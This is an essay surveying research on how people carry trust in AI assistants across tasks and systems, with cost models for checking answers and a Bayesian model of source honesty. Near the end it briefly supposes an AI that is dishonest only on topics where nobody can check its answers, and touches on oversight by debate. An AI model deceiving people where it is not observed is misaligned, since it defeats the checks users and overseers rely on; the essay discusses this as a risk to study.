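The best evidence that people carry too much of their trust from one task to another comes from an older study, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023). In it, 203 people answered trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics, in 16 sets of 12. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI. Two thirds of them then saw the real scores. The researchers had matched the AI's scores on each topic to those of the human partners, so both kinds of partner had nearly the same strengths and weaknesses.

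Participants still expected an AI's abilities to be much more closely correlated across topics than a person's. They learned some of the differences between topics, but their estimates for the AI stayed too close to its overall average. In the group with the weaker AI, estimates fell by similar amounts on all four topics after the first round, even though those for mathematics and video games were already too low.

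It may have been reasonable at first to expect a high correlation between topics. The "AI" was really a set of language models that the researchers had chosen separately for each topic to match the human scores, and a single model might have performed more evenly. But this expectation became harder to justify with experience. By the last round, participants had seen the partner's results on 36 questions in each topic. With a prior that has the weight of ten questions, a topic's own record should then make up 36 / 46, or 78%, of the estimate. Participants who still guessed near the average were probably pooling too much across topics or had forgotten some of the scores.

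### Learning from a single answer

An earlier and much larger survey seems to show the opposite, that people carry over almost nothing. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 judgments on questions from 79 tasks, from law and literature to logic puzzles. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different one, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates. The researchers had to train a program to find pairs that would change people's minds, and used it to choose most of the later questions.

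That program predicted that a wrong answer to a chemistry question was likely to change people's beliefs about a question on metabolism, while a right answer about a television sitcom was unlikely to change their beliefs about arithmetic. In general, it predicted a 46% chance that a wrong answer would change a belief, compared with 32% for a right one.

These results can be consistent with the carry-over in the 2026 experiment, because participants in that experiment saw ten answers on a task before moving on, while survey participants saw one. Suppose someone has a carry-over of 0.3 and expects an AI to be right 70% of the time, with a prior that counts as much as ten answers.

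| What they see on the first task | New estimate for that task | Change in estimate for the second task |
|---|---|---|
| One right answer | 73% | +0.8 points |
| One wrong answer | 64% | −1.9 points |
| Nine right answers out of ten | 80% | +3.0 points |

Few people would bother to revise an estimate by less than a point, so a survey that showed them one answer would record no change. By the same arithmetic, wrong answers have more effect because they are more surprising to someone who expects the AI to be right. Many random pairs from 79 tasks also have less in common than two jobs people give the same assistant. Finally, the survey measured changes in each person's beliefs, so it excluded the differences in personality that may inflate the 2026 figure.

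Vafa and colleagues focused on what happens when people use such inferences to decide which questions to give a model. They imagine two models that answer all arithmetic questions correctly. The first can do only arithmetic, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. Suppose there are 100 questions of each type. A user who sees that the first model can only do arithmetic gives it just the arithmetic questions, and it gets all 100 right. The user sees the second model succeed at arithmetic and multivariable calculus, assumes it can do all mathematics, and gives it all 300 questions. It gets 200 right, or 67%. The second model is at least as good on every question, but it makes 100 mistakes in use while the first makes none.

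They tested eight models for this effect, using the trained program's predictions in place of real users. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when right and wrong answers counted about equally. It came last when a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one, as it might for someone who uses a model only if they are 99% sure of it. But the scores were very close. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best model, a small one called Alpaca, scored 0.392. All eight models are now obsolete. The calculus example is still a good reason to care about which questions people choose, but the survey is weak evidence that better models do worse in practice.

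### Similar tasks

Whether people carry trust from one task to another depends heavily on how alike the tasks seem to them. Soh, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, showed this with robots. Their 32 participants watched a real robot pick up objects or move around a flat, and rode in a simulated self-driving car that parked or dealt with traffic. In each setting, they saw the machine either succeed at two tasks or fail at two, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it to do three others.

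After people watched the household robot do a task, their trust in it for another task of the same kind differed by only 0.28 points from their trust in it for the task they had watched. For a different kind of task, the difference was 1.78 points. Watching the robot also changed people's trust more for similar tasks, but it changed their trust somewhat for dissimilar ones too, so seeing it succeed with a bottle slightly affected whether they thought it could find the door.

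After a success, trust carried over better from a hard task to easier ones than from an easy task to harder ones. In the driving experiment, people's ratings for easier tasks differed by 1.25 points on average after they had seen the car succeed at a hard task. After they had seen it succeed at an easy task, their ratings for harder tasks differed by 2.43 points. This makes sense because a car that can park between other cars can presumably park in an empty lot. Failures seemed to count more against harder tasks than easier ones, but that result wasn't statistically clear.

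People also filled in a standard questionnaire about their overall trust in the robot. Their scores correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with their trust on tasks like the ones they had seen, but only at 0.5 to 0.6 with their trust on tasks of a different kind. A survey that asks people how much they trust an assistant may therefore mostly measure how much they trust it on the kind of task they last saw it do.

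Soh and colleagues turned these findings into mathematical models of trust. In one of them, each task has a position in a space, based on the words that describe it, and the correlation between the machine's abilities on two tasks falls as the distance d between the tasks grows. In a simplified version, the correlation is e^(−d²), which gives 0.78 for tasks half a unit apart, 0.37 for tasks one unit apart and 0.02 for tasks two units apart. The person updates by Bayes' rule, so the model extends the carry-over formula from two tasks to many. Their models predicted people's trust on new tasks better than older models that gave a robot a single level of trust.

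This was a small study of self-reported trust. It shows how people reason about trusting an AI, but it doesn't test whether they are right. People can carry over a sensible amount of trust between tasks that seem alike and still go wrong if the AI is much better at one than the other.

### Projecting human difficulty

People know roughly which abilities go together in other people. For example, someone who can do calculus can nearly always add. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) argue that people apply this knowledge to AI through "human projection", the assumption that whatever is hard for humans is hard for machines. Human projection would also explain the finding by Vafa and colleagues that people generalise from mathematics to physics but not to literature, because people think of mathematics and physics as related abilities.

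To test for projection, Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT 3.5 414 school mathematics problems. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, and the problems that people found hard were no harder for it than the rest. They then paid participants to predict how either ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person would do. For each 10-point rise in the share of people who failed a problem, predictions fell by about 6.5 points for a person and about 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Participants assumed that how hard a problem is for people matters less for an AI, but they still gave this far too much weight on these problems. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when they saw it fail a problem that was easy for people than when it failed a hard one, and gained more when it solved a hard problem than when it solved an easy one.

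Another experiment tested whether experience corrects this. Participants made 60 choices between a person and an AI, half on easy problems and half on hard ones, and saw each time whether their choice succeeded. The person was right 78% of the time on the easy problems and 23% on the hard ones, while the AI was right 66% of the time on both. Participants then chose who should handle ten more problems of each kind. Choosing the person for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones was best and would give 14.4 right answers on average, compared with 13.2 for using the AI for all 20.

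When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants gave it every problem, and 55% made the best choice. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", only 15% gave it every problem, and 73% made the best choice. Each group had only about 60 people, but the direction of the difference makes sense. Some people saw the AI do better on hard problems and concluded that it must be better on easy ones too, as a person who did so well would be. This is global trust, and a third of the group with the humanlike AI still showed it after 60 rounds of feedback.

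Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and raising children. Dewey sometimes misunderstood a question and answered a different one. The researchers chose pairs of answers from real conversations. Parents had rated both answers to the same question as equally useless, but one was a more understandable mistake. For example, if a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is useless but understandable, while a recommendation for baby food is odd.

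In one study, 451 current or expectant parents saw understandable mistakes by a chatbot called Dewey, and 454 saw odd ones. The odd mistakes reduced trust in Dewey by 75% more. Participants were then offered a link to either Dewey or parenting articles, and 39% of those who had seen odd mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the others. Only about six people in the odd-mistakes group (1.3%) and about fifteen in the other group (3.3%) went on to use it, so the choice of link is better evidence than actual use.

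Dewey's answers were mostly very useful, so parents who gave up on it because of an odd mistake missed out. It is less clear whether they reasoned badly. If bad chatbots make more odd mistakes than good ones, an odd mistake is some evidence that a chatbot is bad, even though it was misleading in Dewey's case. Dreyfuss and Raux show that odd mistakes were a poor guide to how useful Dewey was, but they would need to compare many chatbots to show that such mistakes are a poor guide in general.

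In four experiments, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman also found that people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it make "blatant" mistakes, the kind that even people with little expertise confidently recognise. In one experiment, giving participants more expertise weakened the effect, perhaps because they could then notice subtler mistakes too. A user who judges an AI only by blatant mistakes may trust it too much on topics where its errors are hard to see.

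ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, but the tasks that are hard for AI systems are still not the same ones that are hard for people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls AI performance "jagged" and notes that systems that excel at complex tasks may still invent citations. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that people's intuitions about how AI behaviour generalises across tasks are badly wrong because AI lacks some of the mental processes behind human performance. One is the ability to monitor one's own work and change approach when it is going badly. A student who notices a weakness in one subject can work harder at it, which makes human abilities more even than they would otherwise be.

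Projection may also have affected the experiment with three tasks. The assistant did worst on grammar, which many people would expect to be easy for a computer, so its failures there may have reduced trust more than the same number of failures on travel would have. Since grammar always had the lowest accuracy, the experiment can't separate the effect of these expectations from the effect of low accuracy.

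### Capabilities on display

In all these studies, people saw whether the AI was right, but often people see only what an AI offers to do. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a longer list of functions makes an assistant seem better in general. In July 2026, they showed 270 American Reddit users a post about COVID-19 vaccines with an AI panel beside it. For some people the panel only summarised the post, while for others it also tagged the topic and checked a fact. Half of each group saw a short explanation of how the assistant reached its output.

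People who saw three functions thought the assistant could do more things, with an effect of 0.40 standard deviations. The effects on how intelligent it seemed (0.13) and on trust in its ability (0.11) were not statistically reliable once the researchers corrected for the number of effects they had tested. The explanation had no reliable effect on any outcome measured.

The researchers chose a sample size that could detect medium-sized effects, so the study may have missed a small one. But the result fits the carry-over formula. A panel that offers a fact-check gives users little evidence that its fact-checks are correct, and if their estimate of its accuracy on one task hasn't changed, they have no change to carry over to the next.

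### From one system to another

Trust can also carry over between systems. In *One Bad Apple*, Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) had people use several algorithms for different tasks, such as forecasting and classification. According to Biswas and colleagues' summary, people who saw one algorithm perform badly became less willing to use other, unrelated ones. The proposed explanation is that a failure lowers people's confidence in what humans and AI can achieve together.

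Moral judgments spread in a similar way. In the first of two experiments in *The AI Double Standard* (2024), 720 people read about either a chatbot or a human assistant that behaved immorally. They thought worse of that assistant and of its group (chatbots or human assistants) as a whole. Across the two experiments, people judged AIs as a group more harshly than humans for what one of them had done.

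How much trust people should carry from one AI system to another also depends on how strongly the systems' errors are correlated. Two chatbots that run on the same language model will share many of its errors, so a failure by one is good evidence about the other. A bad sales forecast from one company's software is very weak evidence about another company's program for reading X-rays. Most users don't know which model a product runs on, so they may treat both cases alike.

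People don't always blame an AI for the mistakes of the human expert it works with, though. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to imagine having an ultrasound scan for a blood clot. In some versions, the technician made an error, and in some of those an AI helped to correct it. Across this study and an earlier one of 157 people about academic advising, errors lowered trust in the human expert but had comparatively little effect on trust in the AI. That was reasonable, since the AI had made no mistake and had sometimes helped to correct one. A harder test would have the AI miss the technician's error, so that participants had to decide how much to blame each.

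## Deciding when to rely on an AI, topic by topic

People often misjudge how reliable an AI is on a new topic. Even a user who judged its reliability perfectly would have to decide which answers to accept and which to check.

In a review of research on autopilots and other automatic systems, Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, set out what it means to trust a machine the right amount. They give examples of mistakes in both directions. The crew of a cruise ship trusted a faulty navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground, while some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See describe well-placed trust in three terms:

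- **Calibration** is the match between a person's trust and the machine's capability. It concerns the person's trust, not the machine's stated confidence.
- **Resolution** is how precisely trust tracks differences in capability. It is poor if large differences in capability make only a small difference to trust.
- **Specificity** is how narrowly trust attaches to one function of the machine (functional specificity) or to one occasion (temporal specificity).

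Suppose an assistant answers 99% of history questions and 80% of tax questions correctly, and a user asks equally many of each. If she expects 89.5% accuracy on both, her trust is calibrated on average but has no resolution, because it doesn't distinguish the topics. If she expects 91% on history and 88% on tax, her resolution is still poor, because she expects a 3-point gap and the real one is 19 points. Global trust has low functional specificity, meaning it differs little from topic to topic. Temporal specificity, or how well trust follows changes over time, also matters because an update can suddenly change an assistant's accuracy on a topic.

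### When to check an answer

Let p be the chance that an answer is wrong, L the cost of acting on a wrong answer and c the cost of checking. If a check finds every error and fixing an error costs nothing, checking always costs c, while accepting the answer unchecked costs p × L on average. So you should accept it unchecked when

p × L < c

If an error costs 200 and a check costs 10, it makes sense to accept answers without checking when the chance of error is less than 5%. The table shows the average cost per question for the assistant above.

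| | History | Tax law | Both topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 2 | 40 | 21 |
| Check everything | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Accept history, check tax law | 2 | 10 | 6 |

A user with only an overall score sees an error rate of 10.5% and checks every answer, at an average cost of 10. With a separate score for each topic, she checks only the tax answers, and the average cost falls to 6.

Separate scores for each topic save her money only when an error costs between 50 and 1,000. If an error costs less than that, she should accept even the tax answers, and if it costs more, she should check even the history answers.

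The user can estimate p by partial pooling, or from the assistant's stated confidence if someone has recalibrated it for the topic. Suppose she starts with the overall error rate of 10.5% and gives it the weight of ten checked answers. If the next 12 answers she checks on a topic are all right, her estimate for that topic falls to 1.05 / 22, or 4.8%, and she can stop checking. All 12 would be right 89% of the time if the assistant were 99% accurate on the topic, and 7% of the time if it were 80% accurate.

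Early checks therefore also show whether later ones are necessary. But that information is worth getting only if it could change a later decision. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), AI models had to decide whether to test an imperfect partner before relying on it. Testing was the better choice in 42 of 74 scenarios, and skipping the test in the other 32. The models got 28% of these first decisions wrong, compared with 10% and 4% at the two later stages. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid for a test that cost more than it was worth.

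Real checks also miss errors. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents a cost model in which deeper checks find more errors but cost more, and the worker has to redo the task after finding one. If a check finds a share f of the errors and fixing one costs w, a similar calculation gives the rule that you should accept an answer unchecked when

p × f × (L − w) < c

Suppose fixing errors is free but a check finds only half of them. Checking a tax answer then costs 10 + 0.1 × 200 = 30 on average, compared with 40 for accepting it unchecked. If a check finds only a fifth of the errors, the average cost is 10 + 0.16 × 200 = 42, so checking is worse than accepting the answer, and the user should probably take her tax questions elsewhere.

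Missed errors are a problem with AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. In user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people who reviewed a detailed log of an agent's steps missed small errors that had large effects.

### Comparing the AI's accuracy with your own

When you can't look up the answer and have to choose between the AI's judgment and your own, it makes sense to rely on whichever is more likely to be right. If an AI gets about 80% of tax questions right, relying on it would make an accountant who gets 95% right less accurate and someone who gets 60% right more accurate.

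People are bad at making this comparison by feel. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, asked people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from five facts, such as age and occupation. In a small preliminary study, people's confidence in their answers was unrelated to their accuracy. The researchers therefore estimated each person's chance of being right in another way:

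1. The person answers 20 questions alone.
2. A program works out rules that would produce those answers, such as "if under 25, then no", and the person corrects them.
3. For each new question, the program finds the ten most similar cases with known answers and applies the person's rules to them.
4. The person's estimated chance of being right is the average, over those cases, of w × (1 if the rules give the right answer, 0 if not) + (1 − w) × 0.5.

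The weight w is close to 1 for very similar cases and close to 0 for very different ones. If all ten cases have a weight of 0.5 and the rules get eight of them right, the estimate is 65% rather than 80%. This is a kind of partial pooling with a prior of 50%.

In a test on 30 people, the estimates correlated with actual accuracy at 0.48. When either the person or the AI was right, but not both, the method picked the right one 76% of the time, compared with 67% for a rule that used only the AI's confidence.

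Ma and colleagues then tried three ways of using the estimates, with 289 participants and an AI that was right 70% of the time.

| What participants saw | Accuracy of final decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| The AI's answer and its confidence | 72.0% |
| Its answer and both sides' estimated chances of being right | 75.8% |
| Its answer, but only after answering themselves if they were likelier to be right | 76.7% |
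| Its explanation, with its answer hidden if they were likelier to be right | 75.4% |

Only the fourth design clearly beat showing the AI's confidence (p = 0.027). The other two gains were marginal (p = 0.078). Showing the AI's confidence alone didn't help, since it made people agree with the AI more whether it was right or wrong. These results support comparing the person's accuracy with the AI's, but they come from one narrow task, so they don't show how well anyone could estimate a person's accuracy across many topics.

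### Showing and teaching people where an AI fails

A simpler approach is to tell users how accurate an AI is on each kind of question. A single overall figure can be badly misleading. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) were told the AI was about 76% accurate, although the answers they received came from two systems that scored 87.9% and 62.5%.

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) told people about specific kinds of cases in which an AI tended to fail. This raised overall accuracy in two of three tasks, but not significantly in the third, classifying satellite images. Some of the improvement came from people relying more on the AI in cases without a warning. When people judged reviews, the warnings themselves didn't help, probably because participants knew the AI was likely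 to be wrong but didn't know whether to overrule it.

Uncertainty displays can also make people check answers less. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), one way of showing a language model's uncertainty raised self-reported reliance from about 68% to 74%. Some participants said they had less reason to verify the answer because the tool seemed to have summarised everything important.

People can also be trained to judge when to rely on an AI. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that finds groups of similar cases in which people rely on an AI too much or too little. A language model describes each group in words, and users then learn the descriptions through examples. Training raised people's accuracy from 77.2% to 82.6% when they looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs. It had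 no effect on multiple-choice questions from 14 academic subjects, where people got 74.4% correct after training and 75.0% without it. Recommendations about when to use the AI, shown without training, didn't significantly help on either task.

Everyone in these experiments also saw a card describing the AI. For the traffic-light task, the card listed the AI's accuracy by category, such as 62% for images with one to four traffic lights and 90% for images with more than five. No group went without the card, so the study can't show whether it helped.

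Training may have failed on the academic questions because people were less accurate than the AI. They scored 52.8% alone, while the AI scored 72.9%. Learning that the AI is weak in a subject doesn't help someone who is even weaker in it and has no other source to consult.

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori et al., 2025) therefore measured whether people could predict when the AI would fail. Of the 20 people given the earlier study's descriptions, 18 got better at this, but the effect varied greatly by topic.

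| Subject | Correct predictions before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Secondary-school computer science | 33% | 33% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Predictions improved for ten groups of questions and got worse for four. In those four, people seem to have applied descriptions to questions the descriptions didn't fit. These figures are rough because each subject had only a few questions, everyone saw the same questions before and after training, and there was no untrained group for comparison. Even so, topic-specific trust requires people to recognise which topic a question belongs to, and a wrong match can be worse than no training.

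### Letting software decide

Software can also decide whether to rely on the AI. In "learning to defer", an algorithm learns from past cases that include the correct answer, the AI's answer and an expert's answer. It predicts whether the AI or the expert will do better on a new case and assigns the case accordingly. With several experts, it can learn that one is better on heart scans and another on lung scans.

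This requires a lot of data. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) assumes that the experts' answers are recorded and the mix of cases stays the same, and notes that changes in the experts' behaviour would require a different model. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) proves guarantees for such methods but leaves extensive tests on real data to future work, especially where experts' topics overlap.

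In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version on realistic questions. They used the small model GPT-5-mini and members of the public rather than specialists. The table shows some of the results, with the people's answers combined by majority vote.

| Task | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting deception (Hidden Agenda) | 83.3% | 81.7% |
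| Detecting deception (Web of Lies) | 73.3% | 81.7% |
| Finding facts by searching | 69.4% | 86.7% |
| Understanding long texts | 61.1% | 80.6% |
| Graduate-level science | 44.3% | 68.2% |

In the main test, people did better than the AI on only one of the eight sets of questions, Hidden Agenda, and only by one question in 60. Choosing between people and the AI by topic would therefore have gained only one more right answer in 952 than always using the AI.

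People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so choosing between them question by question could have raised accuracy much more. But when Xu and colleagues gave people the questions on which the AI was least confident, with a separate confidence threshold for each type of question, accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%. The AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was little help in finding the questions that it got wrong and people got right.

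Another option is to send each question to a different AI model, which is called routing. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, compared ten routing methods. With leading models, the best method was about 4% more accurate than always using the best single model, or could match its accuracy at up to 31.7% lower cost. Several routers did no better than the best single model. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) gives the benchmark's average scores for a group of 20 small models:

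| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 68.0% |
| Best router | 71.9% |
| Best model for each set of questions, chosen in hindsight | 73.1% |
| A right answer from any model | 91.6% |

The method in the third row is close to topic-specific trust, and none of the routers beat it. Li and colleagues suggest that much of what routers learn may be broad distinctions, such as the difference between mathematics and code.

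Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, reached a similar conclusion with newer models. Fourteen models each answered 294 questions covering seven types of task, such as mathematics and coding, in three languages. The best single model, Claude Opus 5, got 245 right, and at least one model was right on 29 of the others. Picking the best model for each type of task recovered 21 of those 29. A cheaper set of model assignments, based on both task type and language, got 262 right for $3.33, compared with $7.69 for Opus 5.

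But Lee used the same questions to choose the models and to score the table, so some of the gain is probably luck. When the models answered all the questions again with the same settings, 5.4% of the scores changed. For a developer, the practical conclusion is to try a fixed table of topics on fresh questions before building anything more complicated.

In Lee's test, choosing a model by type of task recovered 72% of the possible gain, but in the test of small models it recovered only about a fifth. One likely reason is that with 20 small models, some will get a hard question right by luck, which makes the possible gain look larger than it is. Lee reduced this effect by counting an answer only if the model was right both times.

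### Topics you can't check

All these methods need someone to eventually find out whether the AI was right. Biswas and colleagues left to future work the topics on which nobody can find out. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people don't get this feedback. Participants discussed five reasoning questions with an AI instructed to argue for particular answers. On the first four questions, the AI was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. The researchers used the fifth to measure how much participants still trusted it.

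When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the AI that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants had little chance of noticing bad advice themselves, because students working alone had scored 47% on these questions, about the same as guessing.

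When you can't check an AI's answers on a topic, you have to infer its reliability from topics you can check. Suppose AI models average 85% on checkable topics, with a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.5 between topics, and your assistant scores 95%. If the uncheckable topic is like the others, the carry-over formula gives an expected score of 85 + 0.5 × 10 = 90%.

The average is the weakest part of this estimate. If models average only 70% on the uncheckable topic, you should expect 75%, and you couldn't learn this by testing on the other topics. It is reasonable to expect a lower average, because developers can more easily train and test models on questions with known answers, and because the topic's difficulty may be what makes it hard to check. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), which is about university mathematics, points out that AI is most useful for unfamiliar problems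 and research-level arguments, which have no quick check. Verifying such work takes nearly as much skill as doing it.

The correlation between an AI's accuracy on different topics is also uncertain. You can test it by predicting the AI's accuracy on a checkable topic from its scores on other topics, then checking its answers. This shows how well the method works across checkable topics, but applying it to an uncheckable one is still a guess.

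That guess is safer if the AI works the same way on both topics. Lee and See distinguish trust based on a machine's performance from trust based on its process, meaning how it works. An assistant that finds the relevant statute and quotes it correctly on common tax questions may well do the same on obscure ones. If it answers the common questions from memory, its record is much weaker evidence about questions that rarely appear in its training data. The guess also assumes that the AI behaves the same whether or not anyone can check its answers, and it fails completely if the AI is dishonest only where nobody can check.

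Partial evidence from the uncheckable topic itself can correct some of these mistakes. Some answers can be checked later, such as a forecast of next year's inflation. But the questions that resolve soonest may be the easiest, and by the time a five-year forecast resolves, the model that made it will be out of date.

Checking an AI's answers for consistency gives a minimum error rate. If you ask each yes-or-no question in two equivalent ways and the AI contradicts itself on 10% of the questions, at least 5% of its answers are wrong, because one answer in each contradictory pair must be. The check can't give a maximum error rate, since an AI can make the same mistake every time.

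Disagreement between models can reveal some of these repeated mistakes. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), a second model of the same size from another family detected errors on multiple-choice academic questions as well as a much stronger model did. On open-ended trivia, stronger checkers did better. However, these tests used questions with known answers, and models that learned the same falsehood will agree on it. Another proposal has two AIs argue for different answers in front of a judge. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) points out that this in effect gives the judge a powerful model as an ally, although oversight matters most when we don't know whether any of the models deserves trust.

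Independent experts usually provide the best evidence. On many topics, users can't check an AI's answers themselves or afford an expert to check every one, but an expert can check a random sample. If 59 randomly chosen answers are all correct, you can be 95% confident that the error rate on that topic is below about 5%. At 500 per answer, this costs 29,500. Spread over 10,000 answers, that is about 3 each, well below the 10 for a routine check in the earlier example.

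The experts should answer before they see the AI's answer, so that it can't sway them. They also need to see enough of the work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, warns that checking a finished paper doesn't verify the reasoning that produced it. Experts also make mistakes. If they are right 95% of the time, they will disagree with even a perfect AI on 5% of questions, and someone will have to work out whether the expert or the AI was wrong.

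## When evidence about honesty should carry over between topics

A source's record on one topic is a better guide to its reliability on another when the same trait affects both, and honesty may carry over between topics more than knowledge does.

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what someone else does, whether or not you can monitor or control them. They were writing about people at work, and divide trustworthiness into three parts:

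- Ability is the set of skills that lets someone have influence in a specific area.
- Benevolence is how much someone wants to do good to the person trusting them, apart from any profit to themselves.
- Integrity is keeping to principles that the person trusting them finds acceptable.

Mayer and colleagues tie ability to a topic. A company might trust an engineer to do a technical analysis but not to make the first call to an important customer. They tie benevolence to a relationship, such as a mentor's attachment to one junior colleague. Integrity seems to apply more broadly. In one of their examples, a manager keeps doing favours for one employee but shows questionable integrity in dealings with others. The employee has good evidence of the manager's benevolence, but may still wonder when the manager will betray her too.

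### A model with two parts

Suppose you think a source is 95% likely to be honest and 5% likely to be dishonest. On an easy topic, such as museum opening hours, an honest source gets 5% of its claims wrong and a dishonest one 50%. You then find that one of the source's claims on this topic is false. If 1,000 such sources made one claim each, the 950 honest ones would make 47.5 false claims on average and the 50 dishonest ones 25. The chance that your source is honest is therefore 47.5 / 72.5, or about 66%.

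On a hard topic, such as next year's house prices, an honest source might be wrong 40% of the time and a dishonest one 70%. The same calculation gives 380 / 415, so the chance that the source is honest falls only to 92%. In general,

odds of honesty after an error = odds before × (honest error rate / dishonest error rate)

The error on the easy topic divides the odds that the source is honest by 10, but the error on the hard topic divides them by only 1.75. Honest sources rarely get easy things wrong, so an error on an easy topic is stronger evidence of dishonesty.

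How much this should affect your trust on another topic depends on how much honesty affects accuracy there. Suppose an honest source of this kind is right about medicine 90% of the time and a dishonest one 50% of the time. If h is the probability that the source is honest, its expected accuracy on medicine is 0.9h + 0.5(1 − h).

| What you have seen | Chance that the source is honest | Expected accuracy on medicine |
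|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 95% | 88% |
| One error on an easy topic | 66% | 76% |
| One error on a hard topic | 92% | 87% |

Even if you were certain the source was dishonest, you should still expect half of its medical claims to be true. If an honest source would know so little about medicine that it was right only 55% of the time, learning whether the source was honest would hardly change your estimate.

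You usually don't know how well informed an honest source is. Suppose a source has a 95% chance of being honest. On any given topic, an honest source has an 80% chance of being well informed, in which case it is wrong 5% of the time, and a 20% chance of being badly informed, in which case it is wrong half the time. A dishonest source is wrong half the time on every topic. One false claim then lowers the chance that the source is honest from 95% to 84%. A second false claim on the same topic lowers it only to 80%, because bad information about that topic could explain both. If the second false claim is on a different topic, the chance of honesty falls to 60%.

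Errors scattered across topics are therefore stronger evidence that a source is dishonest than the same number of errors on one topic. The source could instead be generally careless, but that gives people much the same reason to doubt its other claims. An AI that habitually guesses when it doesn't know something may not be trying to deceive anyone, but its guesses on one topic are still a reason to be careful with its answers on others.

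A source may also be dishonest only on topics where it has something to gain, as Wikipedia's editors think Al Arabiya is when it covers the Saudi government. Suppose 90% of news sites are honest, 5% lie about everything and 5% lie only about their owner, with the easy-topic error rates used above. If a site makes a false claim about its owner, your estimate of its accuracy on other easy topics should fall from 93% to 83%. If the false claim is about a football result instead, the estimate should fall further, to 79%, because a site that lies only about its owner has no reason to lie about football.

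### False in one thing, false in everything

Courts must decide whether to believe a witness about one thing when the witness has lied about another. The maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* ("false in one thing, false in ...") appears in English trials from the late seventeenth century. At first, jurors had to presume that a witness who had lied in testimony was unreliable. By the early nineteenth century, English judges were telling jurors they could presume this but didn't have to. Lord Ellenborough, a senior English judge, pointed out in 1809 that someone who has lied under oath about one fact may still feel bound by an oath later.

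Many American courts still give juries a version of the rule. New Jersey Courts' model instruction *False in One* (1998) lets jurors reject everything said by a witness who deliberately lied about a significant fact, or believe some of it. A footnote tells judges not to use the words "false in one, false in all". The Ninth Circuit's *Credibility of Witnesses*, an instruction for federal courts in the western United States, gives jurors a similar choice and reminds them that people often forget things or make mistakes. CALCRIM, California's criminal jury instructions, has stronger wording, saying that jurors "should consider not believing anything" that such a witness says. In India, the maxim isn't a rule of law, according to a judgment on the legal database Indian Kanoon.

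All three American instructions apply only to deliberate lies about something important. This fits the two-part model, because an honest witness may be mistaken about a date but will rarely lie about an important fact. But the instructions reflect judges' experience and ideas of fairness, and aren't evidence that jurors who follow them reach more accurate verdicts.

The American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore thought the maxim was worthless, partly because it only tells jurors what they are free to do anyway. In *Kadia v. Mukasey*, Posner (2007) calls the maxim discredited and quotes Wigmore's description of it as "primitive psychology". Henry Kadia had applied for asylum in the United States, saying that the authorities in Cameroon had arrested and tortured him for his politics. An immigration judge disbelieved him because of inconsistencies in his evidence. For instance, he dated one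 arrest 8 January in his testimony and 28 January in his written statement, more than four years after the event.

The immigration judge also suspected Kadia of forging a supporting affidavit, because both it and Kadia's own statement spelled "diehard" as "die heart". Posner found that this spelling is common in Cameroon's English. In the model's terms, the immigration judge had badly underestimated how often an honest Cameroonian would write "die heart", and so treated the spelling as strong evidence of fraud. Posner sent the case back for a new hearing without concluding that Kadia was telling the truth, since other inconsistencies might have justified disbelieving him.

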